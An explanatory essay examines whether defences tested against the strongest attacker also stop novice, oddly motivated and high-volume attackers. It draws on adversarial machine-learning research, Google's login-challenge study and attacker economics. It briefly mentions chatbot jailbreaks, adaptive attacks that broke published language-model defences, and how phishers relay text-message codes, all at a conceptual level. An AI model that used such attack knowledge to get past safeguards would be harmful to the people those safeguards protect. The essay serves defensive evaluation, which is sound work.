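# Does defending against the strongest attacker also protect against weaker and stranger ones?

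## The argument that stopping the strongest attacker stops the rest

Security testing means attacking a system on purpose to find out what its defences withstand. Among AI systems, an email filter has to catch disguised spam, a phone's face recognition has to reject strangers, and a chatbot has to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, however cleverly the user words them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Testers can't test against every possible attacker, so the standard advice is to test against the most capable one they can find or simulate.

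This advice relies on the subsumption claim, which says that a defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops all weaker ones. Researchers brought the claim into machine learning from cryptography and computer security. It has a one-line proof, but the people who misuse AI systems do not always fit the proof's assumptions. Some have little skill, some want things that no tester thought of, and some try a very large number of times.

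### Threat models, access and adaptive attacks

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, knows and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can falsify the claim that the defence works. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the machine-learning model's memory, which no defence would survive. So the threat model for an image classifier might let the attacker change every pixel by up to 3 per cent and do nothing else.

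What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This attacker can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to find an input that causes an error. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and that the defender has at most a small, easily replaced secret, such as an encryption key. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 work on cryptography.

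An adaptive attack goes further because its designer builds it with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were all claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven appeared strong because they spoiled the gradients that standard attack programs follow, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence got past six of the seven completely and the other in part.

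Companies often use a red team, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. Worst-case robustness is how well a defence holds against the most damaging attacker its threat model allows.

### The claim in its strongest form

Let L(d, a) be the loss that attacker a can inflict on defence d. Let A be a set of weak attackers and B a larger set that includes all of them and some strong ones too. Then, for any defence d,

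$$\max_{a \in A} L(d,a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in B} L(d,a).$$

Every attacker in A is also in B, so the largest loss in B is at least as large as the largest loss in A. The proof does not depend on the attackers' psychology, skill or motive. If the worst attacker in B succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, no attacker in A succeeds on more than 5 per cent.

In machine learning, the strongest attacker can often do everything a weaker one can. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke an image defence called SABRE, whose designers had replied that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that the threat model of white-box attacks "encompasses the threat model of black-box ...", because anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and watch only the output.

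The same inequality can also reveal faulty tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a more powerful adversary "can always mimic a weaker one". They call it hardness inversion when a defence is reported to do better against the more powerful of two attackers. For example, SABRE's reported accuracy on a set of speech commands was about 84 per cent with no attack and 96 per cent under a strong one. An attacker can always do nothing, so a correct worst-case test could not have shown higher accuracy under attack. After Carlini corrected one line of the evaluation code, accuracy under attack on the image tests fell to zero.

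Cryptographers have built their definitions on this reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001) holds that a designer can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing power, but not about their strategy. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the definition: a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary who runs for time at most t breaks it with probability at most ε. This includes experts, amateurs and people who find a method by luck. The definition works because the designer can make ε extremely small. In an example from George Mason University slides, an adversary performing 2⁶⁰ operations a second since the big bang would gain an advantage of less than one in a trillion.

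### Four conditions

The inequality gives real protection only under four conditions. Sound encryption, taken as mathematics, meets them. AI systems often miss at least one.

For the argument to hold, the test has to cover everything that weaker attackers might do. Papers on image defences have often justified their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. A tester who allows only small pixel changes has left that person out of B, so the inequality does not apply. Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes the model will get one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary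 inputs, which made the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

The gap can also lie outside the model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier imagines an intruder who breaks into the computer and swaps the labels "stop" and "45 mi/h", which is far easier than fooling the classifier. Attackers mostly bypass encryption in the same way, through the weaker software around it. Even when B is complete on paper, testers try only part of it, so the worst loss they find may be smaller than the worst possible loss. A weak attacker can then cause a larger loss than they measured without contradicting the proof.

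The argument also requires all the attackers to threaten the same harm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A test with that goal doesn't measure whether someone can get a harmless program blocked, which a person with a grudge against the program's maker might want to do. The two attackers need different loss functions L, and the maximum of one does not bound the other. Encryption mostly avoids this problem because its definition of a break is so broad. An eavesdropper who cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts cannot learn anything else useful about the contents either, whatever their motive.

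A third condition is that the defence stops attacks rather than just making them harder. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published language-model defences, fully or substantially, with adaptive attacks. They ask whether a defence works and leave aside how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours does not offer real security of the cryptographic kind. Yet most practical security works by making attacks harder. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, describe the aim as making an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. The strongest attacker gets through a defence of that kind, so the right-hand side of the inequality is a total loss, and the bound is true but gives no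 information about other attackers. A worse mistake is to conclude that such a defence stops attacks because one test failed to break it. A red team may give up after two weeks because its contract ends, and the developer may record that the defence held. A less skilled person with six months to spare, or with a copy of somebody else's method, can then break it.

Finally, the argument works only if the number of attempts does not matter. Suppose that an attack on some service succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If users make 50 million attempts, the expected number of successes is 500, yet a red team that makes 1,000 attempts on the same defence has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing none. At a success chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt, the scale of the cryptographic example, 50 million attempts would yield an expected 0.00005 successes, which is why cryptographers can ignore the effect of many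 people trying. In the AI case, the inequality still bounds the success rate per attempt, but the harm depends on that rate multiplied by the number of attempts.

Three kinds of actor make these conditions harder to meet. A low-skilled actor, or novice, has little skill or experience in the kind of harm concerned, though perhaps plenty of time. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that sorts photographs into hot dogs and everything else. People with no apparent expertise fooled it, in one case with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. An oddly motivated actor wants something that the threat model leaves out, or wants it for reasons that weaken the usual deterrents. The "content troll" whom Gilmer and colleagues describe would be pleased to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. A high-volume actor makes many attempts. This can be one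 operator with a script or a crowd whose members each try once or twice. The categories overlap. The Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016 were ordinary people, numerous and apparently not motivated by money.

### A bound is not a ranking

If all four conditions hold, the worst-case result is an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do to a given defence. But a developer can't tell from it which of two defences to install. For example, one defence might fail equally often against everyone, while another is poor against experts and very good against novices.

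| | Failure rate against experts | Failure rate against novices | Worst case | Failures in 100 attempts, 95 of them by novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Defence 2 | 40% | 1% | 40% | about 3 |

A tester who looks only at the worst case will choose defence 1. Both bounds are correct: novices do no better than 20 per cent against the first defence and no better than 40 per cent against the second. But the second bound is very loose, and the choice turns on the looseness. If every success does the same harm, defence 2 is the better one as soon as novices make more than about 51 per cent of the attempts. (If an expert's success does far more harm than a novice's, the balance shifts back, so a developer has to weigh attackers by number and by harm.)

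Real defences show the same dependence. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers, one undefended and two trained to resist altered images. One of the trained models beats the undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The other is not the best choice at any frequency of attack, even though it resists attack better than the undefended model and makes fewer ordinary errors than the first trained model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calculates when a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool deliberately, is worth using. Such models usually lose some accuracy on normal inputs. If a normal model is right a share A of the time, a share p of all inputs are attacks, every attack on the normal model succeeds, and all errors are equally bad, then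 a robust model is better only if it gives up less than A × p in accuracy. With 95 per cent accuracy and 1 per cent attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. At 10 per cent attacks, 85.5 per cent would be enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of training, which can be a hundred or more times higher for a robust model.

### The realist reply

Some researchers, many of them from industry, object that the worst-case attacker of the machine-learning literature hardly exists. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for that attacker in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages criminals use to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these, stopping once they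 had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Of those 100 pages, 25 had a restyled company name, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used such methods for decades, without needing to compute gradients.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses elaborate ones, because the sample held only pages the detector was unsure about. A page that it confidently misclassified as legitimate would never have reached an analyst. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell with certainty whether an attack was computed or was an educated guess. In their slides presenting the work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

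There may be no single "strongest attacker", because strength depends on the defences and on which resources are scarce. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and abnormal activity before reaching the content classifiers that research papers usually attack, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. An attacker who is strong against the classifier alone may therefore get nowhere. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams evaded every detector on every page. The winners, a team of two, used only 320 queries but took 42 days. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Which of them was the stronger attacker depends on whether queries or working hours are scarce.

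Later work has mostly supported the realists on access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that the six most-studied attacks were all relevant in practice, but that researchers tended to assume the attacker had too much data and too many queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers do worse against commercial cloud services than published success rates suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intruders.

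None of this contradicts the inequality, and Gilmer and colleagues, among the sharpest critics, state its premise themselves. The dispute is over how to use a limited budget. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may properly assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They add that a company should first estimate what an attack would cost and earn the attacker, and that a defence which stops only poorly informed attackers still has value, because those attackers are the common ones. Carlini and colleagues disagree with that last point. They consider stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and no indication that the defence will survive the next attack.

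The two sides differ mainly in how long they expect weak attackers to stay weak. The realists' records come from a period when cropping a logo was enough, and people have no reason to try a harder trick while a simple one works. We can't tell from those records what the same people would do once the simple trick failed. The records are therefore weak evidence for dropping worst-case tests, but much stronger evidence for running other tests alongside them. Evtimov and colleagues found that unsophisticated attacks on deployed systems were more probable than the kind in research papers, and just as hard to defend against.

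## Login checks against bots, bulk phishing and targeted attackers

The subsumption claim largely holds for the checks that protect online accounts. When someone signs in to a Google account with the right password but from an unfamiliar device or country, Google may ask for more proof of identity, which it calls a login challenge. The person might have to enter a code from a text message, tap "Yes" on a phone, plug in a small device called a security key, or answer a question about the account. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well fourteen such challenges kept out real hijackers.

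### Three classes of attacker

The researchers from New York University and Google studied more than 350,000 login challenges that Google gave hijackers between February and May 2018. Bots, which try passwords leaked from other sites or guess common ones, received 300,000. Phishers, who had collected passwords in bulk, received 50,867. The remaining 453 went to targeted attackers, who sought access to 214 specific accounts and often used messages written for one victim.

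The table shows the share of challenges that each class of attacker failed, with margins of error where they are larger than two percentage points.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 out of 2 |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Question: recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
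| Question: phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |

For text-message codes and phone prompts, the rates fall steadily as the attackers become more targeted. The prompt did at least as well as the code against every class of attacker. A tester who looked only at targeted attackers would have preferred the prompt, and would have been right about phishers too. Doerfler and colleagues think the prompt does better than a text message containing only a code because the prompt shows the login's location and device type, which gives the account's owner a chance to notice that something is wrong.

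The questions don't follow this pattern. Phishers got past the phone-number question about three-quarters of the time, and targeted attackers only about half the time. Phishers probably did well because their fake login pages ask for the phone number along with the password. A targeted attacker could do the same, so the gap may reflect what these attackers tried, or just the small sample. The researchers draw no conclusion from the gap, and expect questions to work no better against targeted attackers than against phishers.

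There is stronger evidence that the better question depends on whether the attacker is a bot or a phisher. The phone-number question stopped every bot but only about a quarter of the phishers' attempts, while the question about a recovery email address stopped roughly 70 per cent of both.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the defences work. A challenge counts as successful even if the attacker skipped it to try a different one, as phishers did with 38 per cent of text-message codes and 45 per cent of prompts. Targeted attackers also come back, and their successful attacks involved as many as nine challenges. If each text-message code had an independent 76 per cent chance of stopping the attacker, three attempts in a row would all be stopped only 44 per cent of the time.

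Google's checks as a whole stopped more than 99.99 per cent of bots and 92 per cent of phishing attacks, counted by account. Google's *New research* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the study, says the checks prevented up to 66 per cent of the targeted attacks.

### Why a security key stops good and bad phishing alike

No attacker in the study got past a security key, but very few faced one, and only two of those attacks were targeted. If keys stopped only a quarter of targeted attacks, they would still stop both one time in sixteen. How security keys work is a better reason to trust them than this result.

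A text-message code works for anyone who types it in, so a phisher can steal one by putting a fake page between the victim and the real site. When the victim enters a password on the fake page, the phisher passes it to the real site, which texts the victim a code. The victim types the code into the fake page, and the phisher passes that on too. Skilled phishers succeed more often, because more convincing messages fool more people and faster relays deliver more codes before they expire.

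With a security key, the victim has no code to give away. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes the design, which Google built into its Chrome browser. When a user registers a security key with a site, the browser sends the device the site's web address. The device creates a pair of linked numbers for that address alone: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which the site stores.

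At each later login, the site sends a fresh random number. The browser passes this to the device in scrambled form, together with the address of the open page. The device compares that address with the one from registration. If they match, and the user touches the device to show that a person is there, it signs the data with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose a victim types a bank password into bamk.com, the researchers' example of a lookalike address. The phisher can pass the password to the real bank and relay the bank's random number to the victim. But the browser sends the device the address of the open page, bamk.com, and the device doesn't sign because it has no private key for that address. This happens whether the phisher sent a million clumsy emails or spent a month studying one person, because the check doesn't depend on the victim's judgement.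 A bot with a leaked password fails because it doesn't have the device. Schneier, in *On Security Tokens*, quotes Mark Risher of Google, who says that keys limit the threat to "people in the room", rather than anyone in the world who knows the password.

Security keys therefore come close to meeting the four conditions for subsumption for phishing, but other attacks remain. Malicious software on the victim's computer can steal passwords and the cookies that keep a user signed in. Lang and colleagues say that keys make it much more difficult to misuse an account in this way, a weaker claim than the one they make about phishing. The user also has to rely on the key alone, because if an account also accepts text-message codes, an attacker can target those instead. Google's finding that nobody fell for targeted phishing covers people who used only security keys.

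### The cost to legitimate users

Challenges also keep out some account owners. In an experiment by Google, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when challenged, and 34 per cent could not remember their secondary email address. Doerfler and colleagues report that among users on a familiar device or network, only 35 per cent passed a phone prompt, 45 per cent passed a text-message code and 64 per cent passed the phone-number question. These pass rates are probably too low, because the experiment let people skip the challenge after five seconds. Most of the failures came from people who gave up or chose another challenge, and 98 per cent of those who entered a text-message code got it right.

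In ordinary use, about 48 per cent of challenged logins from an unfamiliar device and network succeeded in the same session, though some of the failures will have been hijackers. Within a week, 97 per cent of users had got into their accounts, about the same as for logins with only a password. Even people who had chosen to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password, passed only 67 per cent of the challenges that asked for a security key.

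In January 2018, fewer than 10 per cent of active Google users had turned on any kind of two-factor authentication, and only some of those used security keys. A defence that is best against every attacker still protects only the people who use it. If phishers have the passwords to 1,000 accounts, and 5 per cent of the owners use security keys while the rest have only a password, the keys save 50 accounts. If instead 70 per cent have a phone number on file, text-message codes that stop 96 per cent of phishers save 672. A worst-case test would still rank security keys higher, because it measures only accounts that have the defence.

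For each suspicious login, Google chose the strongest challenge that the real owner could probably pass. People who had set nothing up had to answer a question, which stopped most bots but protected poorly against phishers. Google recommended security keys mainly to people at high risk, such as journalists and political campaign staff.

Governments have since pushed harder for logins that resist phishing. US federal agencies had until the end of fiscal year 2024 to move to them entirely, according to Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*. NIST, the US standards agency, classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted" in its 2025 guidelines. An organisation that still uses them must offer at least one unrestricted alternative, warn users of the risk and have a plan to phase them out. NIST did not ban the codes, because some government services for the public still need them.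 An agency can't easily require everyone who files a tax return to carry a security key, as it can with its staff.

### What an attack has to earn

Most people with weak protection are not hijacked in any given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set out to explain why. About two billion people were using the internet at the time. In one survey, 90 per cent of users shared passwords between accounts, yet estimates put the share of users with a hijacked account at below 5 per cent a year. (That could still be nearly 100 million people.)

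Their explanation is that a mass attacker has to pay for the failures as well as the successes. Suppose that an attacker tries one method on N people. Person i falls for it with probability pᵢ and is then worth Gᵢ to the attacker. Let s be the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud anyway, and C(N) the cost of attacking all N people. The expected profit is

$$U = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N).$$

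The attack is worth making only if the average gain per person attacked, including those who don't fall for it, exceeds the average cost. Having some very easy victims is not enough if the attacker can't tell who they are.

Florêncio and Herley apply this to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do so, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1 per cent. All three are true of about one person in a million. If that person has $100 in the bank and 100 attackers try the same attack, each can expect to make $1 for every million people attacked. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than that, so nobody carries out the attack.

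Careful users can therefore protect careless ones. If nearly everyone resists an attack, it stops being profitable, so the few who would have fallen for it are protected too. This qualifies the point about adoption, but only where adoption is high. If 5 per cent of people use security keys, a phisher loses about 5 per cent of the potential victims and carries on. Better fraud detection by a bank raises s and helps every customer without requiring them to do anything.

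Targeted attackers face a harder version of the same problem. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, where reaching twice as many people costs far less than double, from attacks that need work on each victim. Slides presenting the paper describe a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid for 386 attacks that each took an hour of minimum-wage work. To match the spammer's return, the targeted attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person approached.

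Being more persuasive makes up only a little of this. Herley cites an experiment in which ordinary phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of people and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, or 4.5 times as many. Most spam succeeds far less often than 16 per cent of the time, so the possible improvement may be larger, but Herley still thinks a targeted attacker mainly needs richer victims. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, and the attacker has to be able to recognise them.

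Profitable targets are also difficult to recognise. In an example from Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

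Google's figures fit this explanation. Criminal groups charged about $750 to break into a single account on request, and Google estimated that about one user in a million faced that level of risk. But a customer may want to read a former partner's email rather than make money from it. Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those determined to reach one particular person. It therefore explains why most people escape profit-seeking strangers, but it doesn't show that anyone is safe from an attacker with a grudge.

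### When attacks become cheap

All of this depends on attacks costing something. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", and accepts that if it fell to zero, users would again have to defend against every possible attack. A smaller fall can also make a difference. Suppose a personalised attack brings in an average of 50 cents per person approached. It loses money if each approach takes an hour's work at $7.25, but makes money if a program can do the same work for 10 cents, as AI agents may come to do.

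Exploiting reused passwords may be an example of an attack that became easy enough to be worthwhile. Florêncio and Herley thought it would be hard to profit from reused passwords on a large scale, because an attacker with someone's Facebook password would still have to find the right bank and username. Eight years later, Google reported that most attempts to hijack its accounts came from bots using passwords leaked from other sites. By then, leaks had exposed billions of email records, and attackers don't have to search for the username of an email account because the email address serves as one.

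Defenders can also try to make attacks take more time and money. Herley suggests that banks could create phantom accounts, which look real but waste an attacker's time. If targeted attacks come to take less time and money anyway, attackers who now pursue only a few people will start to pursue ordinary users. At the rates in Google's data, bulk phishers would pass about 40 of every 1,000 text-message challenges, and targeted attackers about 240. If targeted attacks spread, the higher figure, which now describes the risk to a small number of people, would become a better guide to the risk for everyone who relies on text-message codes.

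## Image classifiers trained against worst-case pixel changes

A security key follows an exact rule for matching web addresses, but nobody can write down such a rule for recognising a cat. An image classifier instead learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which label, and an attacker can search for small pixel changes that make it mislabel an image. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images with their correct labels. (Developers train chatbots on attack prompts in much the same way.) This method relies on the subsumption claim, because the trainer prepares the model for the worst change an attacker could make within some limit and expects it to cope with anything milder.

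### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f a model with weights θ. The loss ℓ is large when the model's answer is wrong, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

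The term in brackets is the damage done when the attacker picks the most harmful change for each image. The trainer picks the weights that minimize the average damage.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change to the image and uses the gradient to find how to alter each pixel to raise the loss. It takes a step in that direction and, if the total change exceeds the limit, replaces it with the nearest allowed change. After ten or so steps, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image and repeats the process with new images.

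Everything depends on S. Researchers mostly limit the size of the change in one of three ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for every pixel. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change all of these numbers, but none by more than 1.6 per cent of the full range. An L1 limit caps the sum of the changes. With a limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8, the attacker can change seven numbers all the way from 0 to 1. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few large changes use it up faster than many small ones with the same total. A limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by half its range, or all of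 them by about 0.9 per cent.

An L-infinity attacker who alters every number by 4/255 makes a total change of 48, six times the L1 attacker's limit. But the L1 attacker can change a single number by 64 times the L-infinity limit. Each attacker can make changes the other can't, so neither is stronger, and we can't use the inequality to predict how well a defence against one will work against the other.

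Adversarial training works against pixel changes within the limit used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 95.7 per cent of unaltered photographs but none of those under L-infinity attack. A model trained against that attack correctly classified 71 per cent of the attacked photographs. Better attacks have since broken many other defences, but adversarial training has "withstood this test of time", as Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) write in *Position Paper*. They nevertheless argue that robustness to a single type of attack gives a false sense of security.

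### Resistance to one kind of change and not another

Tramèr and Boneh also tested their models on L1 changes, rotations of up to 30 degrees, and shifts of up to three pixels. The table shows the share of photographs each model classified correctly when the attacker could use whichever of two types of change worked better on each photograph.

| Model trained against | L-infinity or L1 | L-infinity or rotation |
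|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both types | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the types did not conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The model that withstood L-infinity attacks 71 per cent of the time got only about 9 per cent of images right under rotation, barely better than the undefended model's 5.9 per cent. The rotation attack needs no gradients because it tries every small rotation. Tests limited to small pixel changes miss this attack, so they fail the first of the four conditions for subsumption.

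Training on both types recovers most of the loss but leaves a gap of about five percentage points. Tramèr and Boneh prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals it. Many weak features each have an average of η times the label, where η is small, so each is nearly useless alone but together they are reliable. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η can reverse the averages of all the weak features but can't flip the strong one. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect on the weak ones as a group.

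After the L-infinity attack, an example labelled +1 has weak features that lean towards −1, and its strong feature is usually still +1. An example labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature to +1 and its weak features already leaned towards −1. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. A classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, no better than guessing.

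Results on photographs are better. A model trained on both types of change got 61 per cent right, far above guessing, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data. They also found that most photographs resisted either both types of change or neither, which suggests that some pictures are easier to classify robustly.

Testing a model against each attack separately can miss the worst case. In the same experiments, the model trained on both rotations and pixel changes had an accuracy of 65.7 per cent when each image was tested against both attacks and the worse result was counted. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes cut that to 56.0 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, combining the attacks in the same way cut accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent.

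The other result concerns a model trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 changes to MNIST digits. It seemed to resist all three when the attacks used gradients. But it had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, and most pixels in these images are black. The L-infinity limit is too small to raise a black pixel above that threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can do it by concentrating the whole permitted change on a few pixels. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so it doesn't indicate that this would work. Attacks that used only the model's outputs, and so had less information than the gradient attacks, reduced its accuracy to 52 per cent.

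### Where robustness does transfer

Tramèr and Boneh's figures include evidence that training against one kind of pixel change can protect against another. The model trained only on L1 changes classified 53.4 per cent of photographs correctly under L-infinity attack, while the undefended model classified none correctly. The question is therefore which kinds of training protect against other attacks, and how much.

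Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied this with larger photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet. They used 32 attacks, made up of five types at several strengths each. The types were the three pixel limits, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortion, which moves pixels as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. They trained models against each type and tried every attack on every model.

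Models trained against L2 changes were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attack than models trained against L-infinity changes, but more accurate under all the other attacks. Training against stronger elastic distortion generally improved resistance to strong elastic attacks but reduced resistance to all other attacks, including mild attacks of other types.

Which attack counts as the strongest depends partly on how much change the tester allows each one. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges of strength, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

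*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the same lopsided pattern among 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, some limited by the size of the pixel changes and others "semantic", a group that includes natural-looking corruptions. Training against pixel-limited attacks improved resistance to most of the semantic ones, whereas training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to pixel changes. A developer who can train against only one type therefore has some reason to choose pixel changes, but an attacker could still use one of the semantic attacks that this training doesn't help against.

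### Fog and low contrast

Some of the exceptions occur without an attacker. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, each at five levels of severity.

| Photographs | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
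|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 87% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 77% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% |
| Average of all fifteen corruptions | 77% | 81% |

These are averages over the five levels, and adversarial training can reduce accuracy far more under the worst conditions. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) in which it reduced accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

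Which model is better depends on the measure. The adversarially trained model has higher average accuracy, but it is about 8 per cent worse on a second common score, which divides each model's errors on each corruption by the ordinary model's errors on it and then averages the ratios. This score gives more weight to the adversarially trained model's result in fog, where it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the ordinary model.

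Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. High-frequency information in an image is fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next, and low-frequency information is broad variation in light and colour. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail, which much noise and blur affects, and to rely on the broad variation, which fog and low contrast alter. To test this, the researchers added noise confined to chosen frequencies. With noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model did far better.

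Frequency does not fully explain the results, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog cut accuracy in the densest fog from 74 to 46 per cent instead of raising it. Training on a varied mixture of image transformations, a method called AutoAugment, worked much better. Even after the researchers removed the brightness and contrast transformations from the mixture, accuracy rose to 95 per cent both in fog and at low contrast, and it fell on only one of the fifteen corruptions. AutoAugment prepares a model for variety rather than for a worst case, and the researchers did not claim that it stops deliberate attacks.

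These results are from 2019, and the networks were small by today's standards. The 2025 finding that pixel-size training helps against most semantic changes is consistent with both the rise in the average and losses on some changes, such as fog. For a camera on a car, a loss in fog could matter more than resistance to an attacker who alters pixels, because fog is much more common than such attacks.

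### Changes that a robust model ought to notice

Training can also fail by including changes that it should have left out. The model can then become so insensitive that it gives the same answer even when a change alters what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

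In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 turns it into what people read as a 5. If the trainer has decided that the model should withstand changes to 20 pixels, the new image lies inside the set S around the 3, and the model is trained to answer "3" for every image in S. A model that does this perfectly will label the 5 a 3. The standard robustness test counts this as a success because it is based on the assumption that no change within the limit alters the correct label.

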